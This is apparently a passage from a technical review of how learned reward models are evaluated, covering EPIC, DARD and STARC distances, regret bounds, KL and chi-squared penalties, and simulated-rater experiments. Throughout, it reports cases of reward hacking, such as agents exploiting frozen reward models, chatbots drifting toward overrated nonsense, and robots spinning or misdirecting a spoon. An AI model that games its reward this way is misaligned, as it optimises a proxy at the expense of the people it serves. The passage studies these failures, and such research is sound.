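This works because shaping lowers the reward of every step out of a high-potential state. The average reward for leaving a state therefore reveals the state's potential, and the formula uses these averages to cancel it. Suppose the world consists of a left bank, a bridge and a right bank, the real reward is zero everywhere, $\gamma = 1$, and shaping gives the bridge a potential of 5. Stepping onto the bridge pays 5. A random jump from a bank lands on the bridge one time in three, for an average of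 5/3. A random jump from the bridge lands on a bank two times in three, for an average of −10/3. The average over all jumps is zero. The canonical reward for stepping onto the bridge is then

$$5 - \tfrac{10}{3} - \tfrac{5}{3} - 0 = 0$$

which is the reward without shaping.

The next ingredient is a coverage distribution, the collection of steps on which the evaluator compares the two rewards. It might come from an agent that moves at random. The evaluator computes both canonical rewards for each step and takes their Pearson correlation $\rho$, which does not change when someone multiplies either reward by a positive number. The last operation turns the correlation into a distance:

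$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. This is harmless if episodes never end, as Gleave and colleagues assume. If episodes end at a goal, the evaluator has to extend them with zero-reward steps, as Knox and colleagues do with clips. Otherwise, EPIC will not distinguish a penalty for each step from a bonus.

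Because EPIC compares rewards directly instead of comparing behaviour, it can detect differences that a test run would miss. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid, one of which places a cliff with a penalty beside the shortest path. An agent that always moves where it intends takes the same path under both rewards. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under the cliff reward takes a detour, even though the detour is also penalised. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

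They also trained agents to steer around a wall in a maze, with rewards learned in several ways from error-free data that a program generated from the reference reward. The distances below were computed using a mixture of random and expert movement in the original maze.

| Reward used in training | EPIC distance from reference | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reward | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
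| Learned from numerical reward labels | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

A small distance went with a good score, including in the second maze, where nobody had measured the distance.

A poorly chosen coverage distribution can make the distance misleading. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the reference everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent trained on it scored −30.4. Yet Mirage's distance from the reference was only 0.017 with random movement as the coverage distribution, and 0.00005 with expert movement. Random movement rarely reaches the spot, and the expert's route around the wall to the goal doesn't pass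 close to it. The mixture reached the spot often enough to give a distance of 0.397.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat{R}}) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat{R})$$

$\|R\|_2$ is the root mean square of the reference reward, which measures its typical size. $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two best policies. It is the smallest number such that neither policy makes any step, at any time, more than $K$ times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution.

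The bound is very loose. With $K = 1$, $\|R\|_2 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1 and a regret bound of 160. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so the totals for any two policies can differ by at most 200. At a correlation below about 0.97, the bound exceeds 200 and is uninformative. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 2 would require a correlation of 0.999997.

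These figures are for the best possible $K$. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, an evaluator might cover all 400 combinations of square and action equally. If the agent always starts on the same square, its first step is certain under its policy but makes up only 1/400 of the coverage distribution, so $K$ is at least 400. The distance then has to be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be informative.

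The factor of 16 is the product of three worst-case factors: 2 because the two rewards may differ on both policies, 2 for converting the distance into an average error, and 4 for undoing the canonicalisation. In practice, these worst cases rarely occur together. In the maze, the preference-trained reward had a distance of 0.057 and produced a nearly expert agent, so EPIC predicted performance well there despite the weak guarantee.

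Regret can be low even when the learned reward is far from the reference reward. For example, in an environment where actions have no effect, every policy earns the same reward, so regret is always zero.

### What DARD and STARC change

Canonicalisation averages over jumps between random states, many of which are impossible, such as going straight from the left bank to the right in the bridge example. A hand-written reward function gives a sensible number for such a jump, but a learned one had nothing like it in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The paper's distance, DARD, replaces the random states with ones that a model of the environment predicts could come next.

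To show the problem, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that matched a shaped version of the reference on every possible step and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a game of dodging bouncing balls, its distance from the reference was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. An agent trained on this reward did at least as well as one trained on the reference.

Learned rewards showed a similar problem. On a task of reaching a target with a robot arm, agents trained on a reward fitted to numerical labels scored 82, and agents trained on a preference-based reward scored 33. EPIC put the preference-based reward slightly closer to the reference, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the label-based reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances were close, at 0.050 for the label-based reward and 0.064 for the preference-based one, even though the second led to less than half the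 score.

Unlike EPIC, DARD relies on the environment staying roughly the same after testing. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the real differences.

Skalse and colleagues make two further criticisms. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards rather than on how much an agent could gain or lose. If the best and worst policies differ by 1 in expected return, a loss of 1 is the largest possible, even if individual rewards run into the thousands. EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank every policy the same way. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. A reward of 10 for one place and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for both, so no policy becomes better or worse, but the canonical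 rewards differ.

STARC is a family of distances that removes this difference along with shaping. One version canonicalises with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is now a state that the action can really lead to, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that a fixed policy $\pi$ would earn from $s$. If $\pi$ acts at random, the result is how much better the action is than acting at random. Dividing by the overall size of the canonical reward removes scale, and the distance is the gap between the two results.

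Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a fraction of the gap in expected reference reward between the best and worst policies. This regret covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the expected learned reward, so the guarantee holds even if training doesn't find the best policy. The constants in the bounds depend on the environment.

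One experiment compared the distances by checking how well each correlated with regret. It used 49,152 generated pairs of rewards and small, randomly generated environments, each with 32 states and four actions.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, root-mean-square sizes | 0.856 |
| STARC, mean absolute sizes | 0.873 |

Squaring these correlations shows that EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and the better STARC version for 76%. The experiment measured regret only between the best policies for each reward, which is narrower than the worst case in the theorem. The rewards were also random, so the results don't show how well STARC works on the particular mistakes made by a reward model fitted to comparisons.

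STARC distances are harder to calculate in larger environments. On a robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself as 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 to a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 to a random reward and 1.71 to the negated reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, so an evaluator could use them to choose between candidates. But they would be of little use in a regret bound, because most of the smallest estimate is sampling noise.

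### How low training error can coexist with high regret

A developer normally knows how well a reward model fits data like its training data. This is less informative than it seems, because training the policy changes which behaviour the reward model has to score.

A hypothetical chatbot gives good answers, worth 1, about half the time and poor answers, worth 0, the rest of the time, except that one answer in 10,000 is confident nonsense, also worth 0. A reward model scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives the nonsense a 2. Its average error is 0.0002, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.999. But a policy that maximises the learned reward produces only nonsense, so its regret is 1, the maximum. The average error is low only because the data contain so few of the answers that the model gets wrong, and training the policy makes those answers common. Mirage is an example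 of the same problem in a maze.

This can't happen if the data include every possible behaviour and the error is small enough relative to how often the rarest one appears. One step in Gleave and colleagues' proof shows that regret is at most $2K/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error over the coverage distribution. In the chatbot example, a whole answer is one step, so $\gamma$ can be 0, and $K$ is 10,000. The bound is 4, which is useless, but it would fall to 0.1 if the average error were 0.000005. No single error threshold is safe for all datasets, because the harmful behaviour could always be rarer.

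For language models, the threshold cannot be met in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for text that an open reward model would score highly. The chatbot Llama 2 would write the highest-scoring string they found with probability about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that always wrote that string would raise $K$ to about $e^{1340}$, and no achievable error is small enough to compensate for so large a $K$.

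### What a penalty for moving away changes

A KL penalty makes rare answers expensive. In the chatbot example, the policy that maximises learned reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence can be calculated exactly:

| $\beta$ | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

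With a strong penalty, training on the flawed reward model still nearly doubles the policy's true reward. Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the policy much worse than it was before training. The right $\beta$ depends on how rare the nonsense is and how much the reward model overrates it, but a developer who sees only the learned reward doesn't know either of these things.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this situation. Let $r$ be the correlation between learned and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward there. If $J$ is average reward per step, then

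$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\hat{R}}(\pi) - J_{\hat{R}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when rare behaviour becomes common. In the chatbot example, $\chi^2$ is 9 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 6,600 at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.46 in the first case and allows a loss of up to 0.31 in the second, and the actual changes are almost exactly equal to these bounds.

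Finding $r$ is difficult. Suppose the developer pays experts to give the true reward of 1,000 answers from the starting policy. Nine times out of ten, this sample contains no nonsense. The measured correlation is then 1, the penalty in the formula disappears, and the guarantee places no limit on the amount of training.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties on tasks with a reference reward. In a traffic simulation, they used average speed, a hand-written reward, in place of a learned one, and total commuting time as the reference. Cars trained on average speed without a penalty blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting. These cars scored −57,000 on the reference reward, compared with −2,280 for the starting policy. The usual KL penalty on actions raised the score to −1,330, and a chi-squared penalty on the situations and actions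 that occur raised it to −1,150.

Penalising changes in actions alone can fail when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to dangerous glucose levels. None of the penalties on actions alone improved on the starting policy, but penalties that included the resulting glucose levels did. For a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

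All these scores are for the penalty strength that did best on the reference reward. They show what a penalty can achieve when the best strength is known, but a developer without a reference reward would have to guess the strength.

Kwa and colleagues find that when a reward model's errors can be arbitrarily large, the result of optimizing against it depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one in a million of the starting policy's answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand gains at least about 1 in average learned reward, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006 nats. A policy that produces answers with errors above a million once in a million gains as much with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. A policy can therefore reach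 any average learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and becoming no more useful.

Errors may instead be light-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare at a roughly exponential rate or faster. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then makes true reward rise without limit, provided that the errors are unrelated to an answer's quality and that quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. In the chatbot example, the errors are related to quality, since the model's only errors are on worthless answers. Kwa and colleagues think errors in real reward models are probably related to quality too.

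"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails and mostly found none, although one test on random text was ambiguous. It measured the tails of the learned reward, because measuring the tails of the error would require the true reward. The paper also notes that its theorem shows only that useless high-scoring policies exist, and that training may not find them.

### Using the distances without the true reward

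EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare a learned reward with a reference reward, which doesn't exist for most RLHF tasks. Later work has tried measures that need no reference, and developers often use accuracy on held-out comparisons instead. Gleave and colleagues offer two ways to keep using a distance.

One is to pay once for an accurate stand-in. If the true reward is expensive to evaluate, researchers can query it a limited number of times, fit a proxy $R_P$, and compare every later reward model with the proxy. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward,

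$$D(\hat{R}, R) \le D(\hat{R}, R_P) + \epsilon$$

Suppose the proxy is 0.1 from the true reward and a reward model is 0.1 from the proxy. The model is then at most 0.2 from the true reward, which means a correlation of at least 0.92. Distance from the proxy is therefore enough to reject models that are far off, but not to rank good ones. A model that copied the proxy, including its errors, would be at distance 0 from it and rank above a model that matched the true reward, which would be at distance 0.1.

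The argument also assumes that someone knows $\epsilon$. This is reasonable when the true reward is a slow simulation, because researchers can run it on fresh cases and measure the proxy's error. Gleave and colleagues also suggest training a proxy on a large set of human data, but in that case nobody can measure $\epsilon$. More data would reduce random error, but it would not correct a bias that the raters share or a wrong assumption about how they choose. Even a measured $\epsilon$ holds only for the coverage distribution used, so a proxy with a mirage could still pass.

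The other suggestion is to train reward models with different methods or data and see which ones cluster together. Gleave and colleagues argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar results. Researchers could then inspect one model closely and apply some of what they learn to nearby models.

In the maze experiment, clustering the four learned rewards would have picked out the right pair without the reference. By the triangle inequality, the rewards learned from numerical labels and from preference comparisons were at most 0.083 apart, while the two learned from demonstrations were at least 0.49 apart. But the labels and comparisons contained no errors, so the two models trained on them had no common mistake to learn.

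Judging accuracy by clustering depends on the models' errors being independent. If two models each correlate 0.9 with the true reward and their errors are unrelated, they correlate 0.81 with each other. If their errors are identical, they correlate perfectly with each other but still only 0.9 with the true reward. The second pair agrees more but is no more accurate, and an evaluator who sees only the agreement can't tell whether the models share errors.

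Training separate models on the same comparisons, or on new ones from similar raters, does little to make their errors independent. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, and the 40% who prefer answer B care five times as much. If all raters always pick the answer they prefer, every Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough of their choices will rank A first. The models will be close to each other, but all of them will be wrong if the evaluator wants the answer with the higher average utility.

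## Experiments on games and robots whose reward is known

The easiest way to get a reference reward is to choose a task that already has one, such as a game or a simulated robotics task with a programmed reward. Researchers hide this reward from the learner and use it to simulate a rater's answers to the comparisons. They then score the trained policy on the hidden reward, often as a fraction of the score achieved by an agent trained directly on it.

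A simulated rater answers instantly and for free, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. According to *Preference Comparisons*, a documentation page for the widely used software library imitation, preferences computed from the ground-truth reward are "currently the only option" built in.

Experiments that hide the true reward must also hide other clues to it. Atari games show the score on the screen, and a reward model could learn to read it. Christiano and colleagues therefore covered the score in all seven of their games, along with the speedometer in Enduro. Episode length can also reveal the reward. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, an agent that gets +1 for every step will learn to stay upright without any comparisons. Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. By default, the imitation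 software library raises an error if episodes differ in length.

A high score may not show that the learner worked out the reward, even when the reward was well hidden. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, examined offline tasks, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero or another constant. On many standard benchmarks, the resulting policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, or better, because the quality of the recordings mattered much more than the rewards. A reward model that matches the true reward's score on such a task may therefore have learned nothing. Shin and colleagues recommend using only tasks on which a constant reward does clearly worse, and they built some new ones. In one, the agent has to circle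 a maze counter-clockwise, although the recordings only show trips between random points.

### People and simulated raters on the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues used both human and simulated raters on most of their tasks. For eight simulated robots, agents trained with 700 answers from a simulated rater did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one.

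The Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, the agent trained on simulated answers matched or came close to one trained on the score, but it never did so in Breakout or Space Invaders. In most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues ran each human experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

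Human raters did better than the simulated rater on two tasks, Ant and Enduro. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run. The contractors were told to put standing upright first, which was a more useful hint than the small bonus for staying upright in the programmed reward. In Enduro, an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom discovers what earns points. The contractors preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another. An agent trained on their choices outscored one trained with the same algorithm on the score itself.

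In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that clips of one to two seconds were too confusing to judge.

The Ant and Enduro results show that a final score depends not only on how accurate the learned reward is but also on how easy it is to learn from. In Enduro, the contractors' choices helped because they departed from the game score. *SENIOR*, a 2025 robotics paper, follows the usual convention of treating direct training on the programmed reward as an upper limit on performance. Its simulated experiments all use a simulated rater, so they could not show training on a person's choices beating that limit.

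The contractors also followed instructions that described the hidden reward in words, rather than expressing their own preferences. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, the instructions said that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. This describes a penalty that grows faster than the distance does, since under a penalty proportional to distance the two clips could tie. Contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes first. The experiment therefore measured how accurately people can apply a reward that someone has explained to them, and left untested whether the method can discover a reward that nobody has stated.

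The robots' original rewards included a penalty for large forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it because raters cannot see these forces in a video. This was sensible for testing the algorithm, but someone training a real robot may care about wear on its motors, which no number of video comparisons would reveal.

Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors similar instructions for nine Atari games and combined up to 6,800 comparisons with recordings of an expert player. Human labels led to a better score than simulated ones only in Beamrider, and to clearly worse scores in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

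The plots of learned reward against game score help explain why. The two mostly rose together with simulated labels, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps, but they did not match in those three games with human labels. In Pong and Breakout, the human cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain learned reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. The human may have favored hits partly because a 1.7-second clip often shows a hit without a point.

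In the games that require exploration, the human preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to help, but it created "reward pits", where the agent could keep collecting learned reward by repeating the same useless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human's dislike of dying and ordinary labelling mistakes also hurt performance. When a simulated rater made mistakes at the same rate as the human raters, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

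A mismatch with the score over short stretches can be harmless. In Qbert, the human labels didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two, but the learned reward still followed the score well over 1,000 steps.

Simulated labels had a weakness too, because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. A choice between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between clips worth 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the size of the gap only if its training data also includes clips worth something in between. This weakness hurt the agent in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player earns a lot by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface, and less by shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface and scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game score. Ibarz and colleagues also blame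 the way they hid the ends of episodes, because the penalty for running out of air was smaller than the gain from staying down and shooting.

### A simulated rater that makes mistakes

A rater who always picks the higher-scoring clip is unrealistic. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a simulated rater with adjustable faults. It scores a clip of $H$ steps as

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

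where $r_t$ is the hidden reward at step $t$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, earlier steps count for less, which imitates a person who mainly remembers how the clip ended. The rater then chooses between two clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with $G$ as the reward and $\beta$ as the rater's consistency (the number called $k$ earlier). At the end, the program flips the answer with a fixed probability. Before any of this, it checks whether both clips are so poor that a person would skip the pair, and whether they are so close that a person would call them equal. The threshold for both checks is 10% of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so the rater becomes more demanding as the agent improves.

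Suppose a walking robot produces two clips of three steps. In clip A it walks well and then stumbles, earning 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. In clip B it recovers from a stumble, earning 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The totals are 1.8 and 1.7. If the policy currently earns 0.5 a step, the threshold is 0.15. Lee and colleagues test one fault at a time, and each version of the rater treats the pair differently:

| Rater | Fault | Answer |
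|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stoc | Random choice with $\beta = 1$ | A 52% of the time, B 48% |
| Mistake | Flips 10% of answers | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Myopic | Short memory, $\gamma = 0.9$ | B, by 1.61 to 1.55 |
| Equal | Calls close pairs a tie | Tie, since 0.1 is below 0.15 |
| Skip | Skips pairs of poor clips | A, since 1.8 is above 0.15 |

The Equal rater would have chosen A earlier in training, when the policy earned only 0.2 a step and the threshold was 0.06. The Stoc rater's answers depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would have made it choose A 73% of the time, so the same setting can make the rater careless on one task and careful on another. The short memory is also more severe than this example suggests, because in the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for walking robots, the first step counts only 0.6% as much as the last.

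Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and a second algorithm, PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, so that the early clips are more varied. Both algorithms learned well from raters whose answers were always correct. Wrong answers, from either Stoc or Mistake, often hurt performance badly. On Quadruped, the harder walking task, the Equal and Skip raters were more useful than the Oracle. The Oracle picks one clip as better even when the difference is trivial, whereas a tie trains the reward model to score the two about the same.

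The Stoc rater matches the learner's assumptions exactly, because both use the Bradley–Terry formula. With unlimited data, its errors would help determine the size of the reward. They hurt here because the learner had limited comparisons, at most 2,000 for the walking robots, and a noisy answer carries less information than a clean one. The Mistake rater is noisy too, but it also breaks the learner's assumptions, because it errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. Building a constant error rate into the learner's model, as the Atari experiments did, made only a marginal difference in a test on the other walking robot.

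The effect of rater mistakes varies widely between experiments. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to press a button. An existing method succeeded in 16% of attempts when the rater got 10% of its answers wrong, and in 2.3% when it got 15% wrong. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. Cao and colleagues then started from a rough hand-written reward, based on distances between the hand, the object and the goal, and used the comparisons only to correct it. This raised success to 98.8% at the lower error rate but only 46% at the higher one. In most of the Atari games, similar error rates had made little difference. Because the effect depends on the task and the algorithm, a developer who knows that raters err 10% of the time can't look it up in a published benchmark.

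Results also differ on how to choose which pairs to show raters. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and found that this led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues saw no benefit from it. Lee and colleagues found it clearly better than random choice on Quadruped, even though it produced more ties.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward

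In all the main experiments above, raters kept comparing new clips while the agent trained. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the reward model then sometimes learned to penalize losing a point but not to reward winning one. The agent avoided losing points by repeating the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies, and raters made no later comparisons that could have corrected this.

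Ibarz and colleagues tested the finished reward models more directly by freezing the one from the most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on, the reward model's score rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly.

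The original agents presumably found some of the same loopholes, but raters then saw the behaviour in clips and marked it down, which changed the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance from such exploitation during normal training, especially when labels were noisy, but they saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. This matters for chatbots because InstructGPT's raters mostly compared answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, which is closer to the frozen condition.

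A policy can perform well even if the reward model trained alongside it is accurate only about what that policy happened to do. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that if a reward can't train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and only used the reward as a training aid. They studied the problem in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using 2,000 simulated comparisons in every setting. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

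More training between rounds made the original agents better and the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that trains for longer between rounds soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running. The reward model is then trained on few comparisons involving the clumsy movements every new agent starts with, and it gives new agents poor guidance on how to improve. An evaluator who looked only at the original agents would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

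A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the reward model had little data about the outer room, and a single network sometimes assigned very high rewards to places in it. With one network, some new agents did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. Averaging five networks lowered the falsely high rewards, and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one network as with five, so their scores did not show that the number of networks mattered.

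McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments are simple and that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. Results also differed between their own tasks, and in a small grid world longer training did not harm new agents. Scoring retrained agents automatically requires knowing the true reward, but retraining them does not. A developer can train a second policy on a frozen reward model and have people compare it with the first.

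### Learning the wrong cause

The failures above involve gaps in the data or errors by raters. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, removed most of these excuses. They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The reward model could observe everything the true reward depended on. It learned from 52,326 error-free comparisons of recorded runs, made by adding random actions to an expert policy. (That is the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, so the data is less varied than the total suggests.)

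The reward models predicted new comparisons of the same kind very well. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored each policy on both rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward: policy trained on learned / true reward | Success rate: policy trained on learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
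| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

The third column rules out weak policy training as the explanation. If the training algorithm had failed to optimise a good reward, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher on the learned reward too. It scored lower on all three tasks, so the learned reward ranked the bad behaviour above the good. This check requires a reference reward, or at least a policy known to be good.

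In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. One input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Suppose this is 30 when the spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when the spoon is 10 cm past it. A correct reward would penalise distance from 0 in either direction. The reward model learned that lower is better, which fits almost all of the data equally well. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head, which earned more learned reward than feeding them would have.

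The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the inputs also included joint speeds, which happened to be slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. The learned reward therefore gave speed a tiny weight, which barely affected its predictions on that data. But the trained policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in the recordings, until speed dominated the predicted reward. The arm did better as Tien and colleagues removed more of these irrelevant inputs.

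Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had only used it incorrectly. Scratching an itch was harder still, and the robot failed at it even with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch, which is close to giving the model the answer.

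A learned reward can also fail when the reward model can't observe a relevant input. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view, so the task was still feasible.

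Tien and colleagues also used raters with the kinds of faults Lee and colleagues had defined. Noise in the answers made the policies much worse but hardly affected the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Skipping pairs of poor clips had helped on Quadruped but hurt here, possibly because this reward model learned only once, from fixed recordings, and had no other source of information about the bad behaviour in the skipped pairs.

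The EPIC distance was also misleading when measured on the recorded behaviour. There, rewards learned from faulty raters were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect raters, but they were further from it when measured on the behaviour of the trained policies. Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy near the recordings with a KL penalty, which they had to estimate with another neural network. The agent learned to exploit that network's errors as well, and its performance got worse. Chatbot developers can avoid this problem because they can calculate the divergence from the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to each answer.

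*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion. It gives the related example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, and it will still score perfectly as long as the coin stays there.

These results are the best argument for experiments with a known reward. With real raters, a developer who saw the arm spinning might blame careless labelling and pay for more comparisons. In these experiments the labels were perfect and plentiful, so the fault must lie in how the method generalises from comparisons, and more labels of the same kind would not have fixed it.

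### Scores from one environment to the next

A known reward also lets researchers measure how well a result in one environment predicts results in another. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) considers robots whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a path's length and jerkiness. Some researchers score the learned weights by how close they are to the simulated user's weights, and others by how much reward the user loses when the robot follows the learned weights.

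In one example, the user gives length and smoothness equal weight. Estimate A puts 40% of the weight on length and 60% on smoothness, and estimate B does the opposite, so the two are equally close to the true weights. On a first route, the user loses 0.08 in reward with A and 0.52 with B. With the goal in a different place, the user loses 0.17 with A and nothing with B. We can't tell from the distance to the true weights which estimate is better on either route, and choosing the one with the smaller loss on the first route would be wrong for the second.

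Wilde and Alonso-Mora then drew random weights for three robot problems. The correlation between closeness of the weights and reward earned averaged between 0.41 and 0.45. The correlation between reward earned in a training environment and in a test environment averaged 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a simulated car and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. It was negative for some users on the first two problems. A high reward in one environment can therefore be weak evidence of a high reward in another, even when the reference reward is exactly right in both.

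### From simulated raters to real ones

Most simulated raters choose clips by the rule that the learner assumes. McKinney and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula both to sample the raters' answers and to fit the reward. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) does the same, except that the simulated person has a consistency of 20 while the learner assumes 1. A learner free to set the scale can correct for this mismatch by making all its rewards 20 times as large, so the mismatch does not really test the effect of a wrong assumption. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, from September 2026, acknowledges that the Bradley–Terry assumption "can be limiting" but still uses it to simulate raters.

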